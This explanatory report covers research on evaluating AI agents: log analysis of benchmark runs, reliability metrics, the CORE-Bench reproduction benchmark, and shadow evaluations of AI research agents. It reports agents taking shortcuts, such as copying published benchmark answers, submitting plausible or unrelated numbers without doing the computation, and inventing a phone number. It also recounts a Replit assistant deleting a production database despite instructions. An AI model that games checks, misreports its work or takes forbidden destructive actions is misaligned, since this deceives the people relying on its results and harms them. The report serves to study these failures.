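Log analysis means reading the record of an agent's actions to see how it reached its answer. HAL's logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, too many for people to read, so Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches the logs for behaviour that a researcher has described. They looked for six kinds of behaviour, including shortcuts, violated instructions and failed tool use, in 1,634 logs from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. They then read a sample of the flagged logs to check the results. Because they checked only flagged logs, they could estimate how often Docent's flags were right but not how much it missed.

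Some of the agents' behaviour inflated their scores. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's published answer instead of doing the research. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents gave a plausible result without computing it.

Other problems probably made scores too low. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though it might have failed anyway. Agents on AssistantBench are told not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it was not sure it had enough evidence.

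An agent that leaks a customer's credit card details also gets the same score, zero, as one that declines to answer. Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that agents had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious mistake in a real product.

Agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and agents may be more likely to get as far as checking on tasks that are easy for them.

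The fault in the TAU-bench scaffold is a form of data leakage, like the errors in the civil war papers. It was not apparent from the scores alone. Without that scaffold, Kapoor and colleagues had only the general-purpose scaffold for TAU-bench.

The HAL team later found problems in its own general-purpose scaffold too. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of the scaffold on GAIA, which found that agents could reach the correct answers through their own files and public copies online. The team closed these routes and fixed bugs that had lowered scores, including one that made the agent fail every task with a spreadsheet. HAL's three best GAIA scores come from this scaffold with 2025 models, so they may be too high or too low.

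### Defining reliability

Even an accurate score does not show whether an agent will behave the same way when it is run again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They drew on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to divide reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics that run from 0 to 1.

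**Consistency** is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, record the share of successes p, and average this over all tasks:

(2p − 1)².

Suppose an agent always solves the same 8 of 10 tasks and always fails the other two. Its p is 1 or 0 on every task, so each task scores 1 and the agent's outcome consistency is 1.0. Another agent solves each task 80% of the time. Each task scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, so its outcome consistency is 0.36. Both agents are 80% accurate, but only the first fails on predictable tasks, which a company can learn not to give it.

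The preprint's version of this formula had a mistake that gave a task zero unless all its runs agreed. The second agent would have scored close to 0 if most of its tasks had mixed results. Four readers spotted the error and the final paper corrects it, though Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old version. The corrected score depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average, because some tasks would score five out of five by luck.

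Two more metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs, one by how often it uses each type of action and the other by the order of the actions. A fourth measures how much cost, time and other resources vary between runs. The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources.

**Predictability** is whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent states its confidence c between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, the predictability score is

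1 − the average of (c − y)².

The predictability score is based on the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues separately report calibration (for example, whether the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence) and discrimination (whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right). An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated and has a predictability score of 0.79, even though its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

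**Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults into the agent's tools, change the format of its data, and reword its instructions. They divide the accuracy under each change by the original accuracy, cap each ratio at 1, and average the three ratios. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.9 on that metric.

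**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm it does:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The language model GPT-4o judges both. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. The safety score can hide them too, since an agent that did severe harm on 1% of tasks and broke no other rules would score 0.99.

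### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 public validation tasks of GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from TAU-bench. They dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent tried each task five times under the same conditions, with further runs for the robustness tests.

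Princeton University publishes the results for each agent. The table compares three models on TAU-bench, using the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
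| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (reported separately) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 59 points and reliability by 0.19. The contrast between accuracy and reliability is sharper on GAIA, where Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20.0% accuracy and 0.76 reliability, and another with 74.7% accuracy and 0.80 reliability.

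Most of the gain on TAU-bench came from predictability, but GPT-5.5's predictability score is little evidence that it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it had stated a confidence of 79.5% on every task, it would have scored 0.837, almost the same as its actual 0.844. Across the 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, while discrimination had improved on TAU-bench but not on GAIA.

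Outcome consistency, averaged over the two benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score about 0.85 if all five of its runs had the same outcome on three-quarters of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

Most agents coped well with faults in their tools, but their performance varied more when the instructions were reworded. The fault test was mild, however. The harness disrupts 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it retries each disrupted call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent as errors. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle real outages.

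### How well the finding holds up

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they could not pick ones that made progress look slow. They also designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically mean higher reliability.

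The attempt to separate reliability from accuracy only partly succeeded. An agent that is always certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it looks more reliable whenever it becomes more accurate. A very weak agent can also look reliable because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. This helps explain why Claude 3 Haiku scores 0.98 for robustness.

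It also means that reliability starts from a high base, which makes its gains look small next to those in accuracy. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap to a perfect score has closed on each measure. On TAU-bench, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the error rate fell by 74% and the shortfall in reliability by 62%, so reliability improved only a little less than accuracy. Between the two GAIA agents, the error rate fell by 68% and the shortfall in reliability by only 17%. The evidence that reliability has improved much less than accuracy therefore comes mainly from GAIA.

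Using equal weights affects the size of the finding more than its direction. On TAU-bench, consistency rose by 0.10 and predictability by 0.46 between the same two models, while robustness fell by 0.01. Depending on the weights, the combined change could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.46, which is always less than the 0.59 rise in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual metrics and choose weights for their own purpose. For example, someone who wants an agent for brainstorming may not want it to be consistent.

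Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, particularly when one has 26 tasks. They also acknowledge that they used only one scaffold per benchmark and that another might give different results. The group has since measured reliability on a revised version of CORE-Bench.

The final paper also partly addresses the objection that newer models might close the gap. The preprint covered models released up to January 2026, and the final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study has no results for models released after May 2026, so it is unknown whether the gap persists in the latest ones.

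A more basic objection is that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree in principle, but think that high-stakes work without human supervision would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They do not expect agents based on language models to reach that level on current trends, though their data cannot show whether this forecast is right. They note that extending the preprint's trend in a straight line would bring agents to perfect reliability in about three years, but they reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

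## CORE-Bench: testing whether agents can reproduce papers, and what to measure once they can

The Princeton group developed CORE-Bench, one of HAL's nine benchmarks, to test whether agents can computationally reproduce published papers. Agents solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks in September 2024 and nearly all of them in December 2025. The group then corrected the benchmark and used it to study what evaluators can still learn once the best agents all score near the maximum.

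### Building the benchmark

Reproducing an ordinary paper can take a few hours, so checking a hundred of them from scratch was impractical. For *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) started instead with CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code, data and software settings together in a package called a capsule. From 5,090 capsules, they selected 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science whose Python or R code ran in under 45 minutes, needed a fairly simple command, and gave much the same results each time. Half of the papers were for developing agents and half for testing them.

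Each paper has one task at each of three levels, which makes 270 tasks. The questions are the same at every level. One might ask for a neural network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training, or for a correlation shown in a figure. The agent solves a task only if it gets every question right. At the Easy level, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it gets instructions and a Dockerfile, which sets up the right software automatically. At the Hard level, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and must install the software, work out which command to run, and find the results in the output.

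Some programs give slightly different results each time, so Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times themselves. They accept any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3).

If the three runs give accuracies of 81%, 82% and 83%, then m is 82 and s is 1, and the grader accepts anything from about 77% to 87%. If all three runs agree, s is 0 and the grader accepts only that exact number. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs, so the grader usually accepts only one value, which caused problems later.

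The best agent in 2024 used GPT-4o with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the group had adapted from the general-purpose AutoGPT in a few days. It solved 60.0% of Easy tasks, 57.8% of Medium tasks and 21.5% of Hard tasks. AutoGPT without these changes solved 6.7% of Hard tasks with the same model. Agents often got stuck because they kept installing the same library. Raising the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the development papers only from 26% to 31%.

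*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the use of CodeOcean because it favours projects that are already reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose such projects deliberately because they needed tasks an agent could solve. But many ordinary papers are not reproducible. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers could completely reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. CORE-Bench does not test whether an agent would recognise such a failure. It also does not test whether the analysis is correct, so an agent would get full marks for reproducing a result inflated by data leakage.

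### Declaring it solved

In late November 2025, the HAL team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the Hard tasks with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the model, then sent the team a scaffold built on Claude Code, which raised the model's score to 78%. The team spent three days checking his results and correcting grading errors. The corrections raised the score to 95%, and the team announced the outcome in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

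Some of the errors came from the zero-width intervals, which made the grader reject correct answers that differed from the team's only by a tiny rounding error. Some questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the reasonable readings. The team also removed a task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

Nobody had noticed these problems while agents were weak. An agent that cannot install the software never produces an answer for the grader to misjudge. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects correct answers on 15% of tasks, spread evenly. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks then scores 17%, and the three lost points are hard to spot among so many real failures. An agent that can solve every task scores 85%, and all of its failures are grading errors. Opus 4.5 was close to the second case, since the corrections recovered 17 of the 22 points it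 had been missing. Stronger agents also solve tasks in valid ways that the designers did not expect.

The 95% score is not comparable with the automatically graded scores on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The team also corrected only answers that the grader had marked wrong, so the corrections could only raise the score.

### Looking for shortcuts as well as errors

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) again used Docent, this time to check whether the answers in failed tasks were in fact right and whether the agent had really reproduced the result in passed tasks. They also looked for answers that an agent could read from a file that existed before it ran anything.

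Of the 45 Hard tasks, 15 had errors and 20 had shortcuts that could have let an agent avoid the real work. The December score therefore does not prove that Opus 4.5 reproduced 95% of the papers, though it may have.

Their corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The best of 20 agents scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. Since scores stayed high without the known shortcuts, the best agents can evidently do most of this work. Nadgir and colleagues also put together 19 tasks from a different mix of fields: ten from engineering, five from physics, and two each from economics and computer science. Twelve agents scored between 84.2% and 100% on them. This is a fairly mild test of generality because the tasks have the same format as the originals.

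Nadgir and colleagues call accuracy "saturated" when the top five agents are statistically indistinguishable. Their test is very lenient because it counts the 39 tasks as only about six (the square root of 39), so it would fail to distinguish an agent scoring 62% from one scoring 100%. This leniency doesn't change the result here, because the top five are too close to separate even if all 39 tasks count in full.

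### Crediting a score to a model

Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% entirely because the scaffold changed from CORE-Agent to Claude Code. But the older Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code (42%) than with CORE-Agent (51%). The HAL team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions help weak models and hinder strong ones.

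The results on v1.1 make a simple explanation harder. Nadgir and colleagues ran each of three models with three scaffolds: CORE-Agent, the open-source OpenCode, and the model developer's own.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

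With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points. With the developers' scaffolds, GPT-5.4 is ahead by one task. An evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was bad at reproducing papers, which is false. (Reasoning settings differ between some of these runs, so the small gaps mean little.)

The logs give some idea of how a scaffold can matter this much. One paper's code crashed because a folder path was too long. With Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. With CORE-Agent, the same model found that its links to the data were broken, searched the web for the published result, and submitted a number from a different experiment. Across all the logs, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they made a targeted fix and 68% when they rewrote the code from scratch. Agents probably rewrite more often on harder papers, but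 the gap was about the same on the 26 papers where agents tried both. Codex CLI agents made targeted fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent agents 49%.

Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues calculate that picking the best scaffold for each task would have given Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores. This overstates what is achievable, because picking scaffolds this way requires knowing the results in advance, and some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

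A score therefore measures a model and scaffold together. The HAL team had assumed that one scaffold would be good enough to compare many models, but now doubts this. Buyers should compare models in the scaffold they intend to use. Even the best score from several scaffolds is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

Agents with the same accuracy can differ on other measures. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4's 97.4% at about 60% lower cost. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five OpenAI agents five more times each and asked how confident they were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of the time but stated an average confidence of 32.1%. If they had always claimed to be certain, their stated confidence would have been off by 7 points instead of 61. Agents stated lower confidence when more of their commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to success. An agent that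 hits several errors while installing software and fixes them all has no reason to doubt its answer.

### Measuring the benefit to people

Accuracy does not measure how much time an agent saves a researcher, so Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study. Five evaluators tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, a mix of award-winning machine-learning papers and social-science papers. In each of the 50 sessions, an evaluator worked either with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI or alone, with web search but no generative AI. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, with at least one attempt in each condition.

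Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with an agent (p = 0.002). The true ratio is probably higher, because evaluators had to stop after three hours, and 5 of the 25 manual sessions reached that limit, while no session with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after the human started it, so human effort may have fallen by more than half.

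However, the five evaluators were also authors of the paper, and they knew when they had an agent. Someone who expects the agent to help might work less hard without it. Nadgir and colleagues published the session logs so that others can check for this. They did not score whether the reproductions were correct, so a quick wrong answer would count in the agent's favour. The study is decent evidence that an agent speeds up this kind of work for people with data-science training, but it provides no evidence on whether their conclusions are as reliable or what they lose by not learning the code themselves.

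### Moving to open-world evaluation

A computer can grade only precisely specified tasks, and developers can train models on such tasks. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how well agents handle messier work. They may also underestimate agents, for example when a CAPTCHA blocks one from a website. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend adding open-world evaluations, which are long, realistic tasks that evaluators run only a few times and judge mainly by studying what the agent did. People can step in when an agent gets stuck on something incidental.

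The first test in CRUX, their project for running such tests, was to publish a simple iPhone app. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 built the app and got it through Apple's review. It made two errors, one of which required a person to intervene: it forgot where its credentials were, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and most of the rest was spent on repeatedly checking its status. One success doesn't show how often agents would succeed, but it was enough reason to warn Apple that it might soon receive a flood of automated submissions.

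In July 2026 the group turned to testing whether agents can do AI research. Existing tests either used tasks with a fixed metric or submitted AI-written papers to conferences. Conference review is erratic, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances, which is the retrying problem again. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed "shadow evaluations", in which an agent is given the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review its work. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers know the subject very well.

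The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about building an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. It had five days, and the researchers then added a sixth.

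The original authors rejected both results, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures:

- **Judgment.** The agents dropped reasonable ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- **Creativity.** AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human ones, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
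- **Backtracking.** Neither agent started again when its approach failed. After its early ideas for an alarm did not work, one agent argued that no such alarm could exist.
- **Use of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Following instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit and would have been rejected without review.

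The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked results to make a paper look better.

### Assessing the rejections

Kapoor and Narayanan presented the study in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. A reader objected that the study tested the scaffold, OpenClaw, as well as the model. How well an agent budgets time and decides when work is good enough could depend on the scaffold. The CORE-Bench results make this a serious objection. OpenClaw also had a bug that forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and the agents lost some of their working memory with each restart.

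Kirgis and colleagues had anticipated the problem and repeated the alarm task using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold built by the model's developer. Most of the failures recurred, though this agent found a real dataset to test on. It used its whole budget in just over two days, while the earlier agents had left most of theirs unused. The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but it covers only one paper, and nobody tested a scaffold designed for research.

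The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected the study's design and how they interpreted the logs. They recruited co-authors with other views, collected predictions in advance, and want critics to join future studies. The low scores seem fairly reliable, since the reviewers point to specific faults, such as a sweeping conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts. The explanation for the scores is less certain, and the co-authors still disagree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on a mistaken belief.

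### Comparing this with reports of faster AI research

Two reports from November 2026 appear to suggest the opposite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

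METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration, as summarised in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

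These findings do not conflict with the rejected papers, because agents can speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and decide when an approach has failed. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a job that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If agents made half of the work 100 times faster and contributed nothing to the other half, research would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98 times as fast.

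Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with METR mainly about what comes next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Kapoor and Narayanan expect fast progress on tasks with a clear measure of success, but do not think it will lead to explosive progress overall. Two rejected papers cannot settle the question, particularly since nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies requires open-ended research.

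Kirgis and colleagues plan further shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They could not properly test Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. Nobody appears to have published a repeat yet, so the rejections apply to models from mid-2026 and may not hold for the stronger ones released since.
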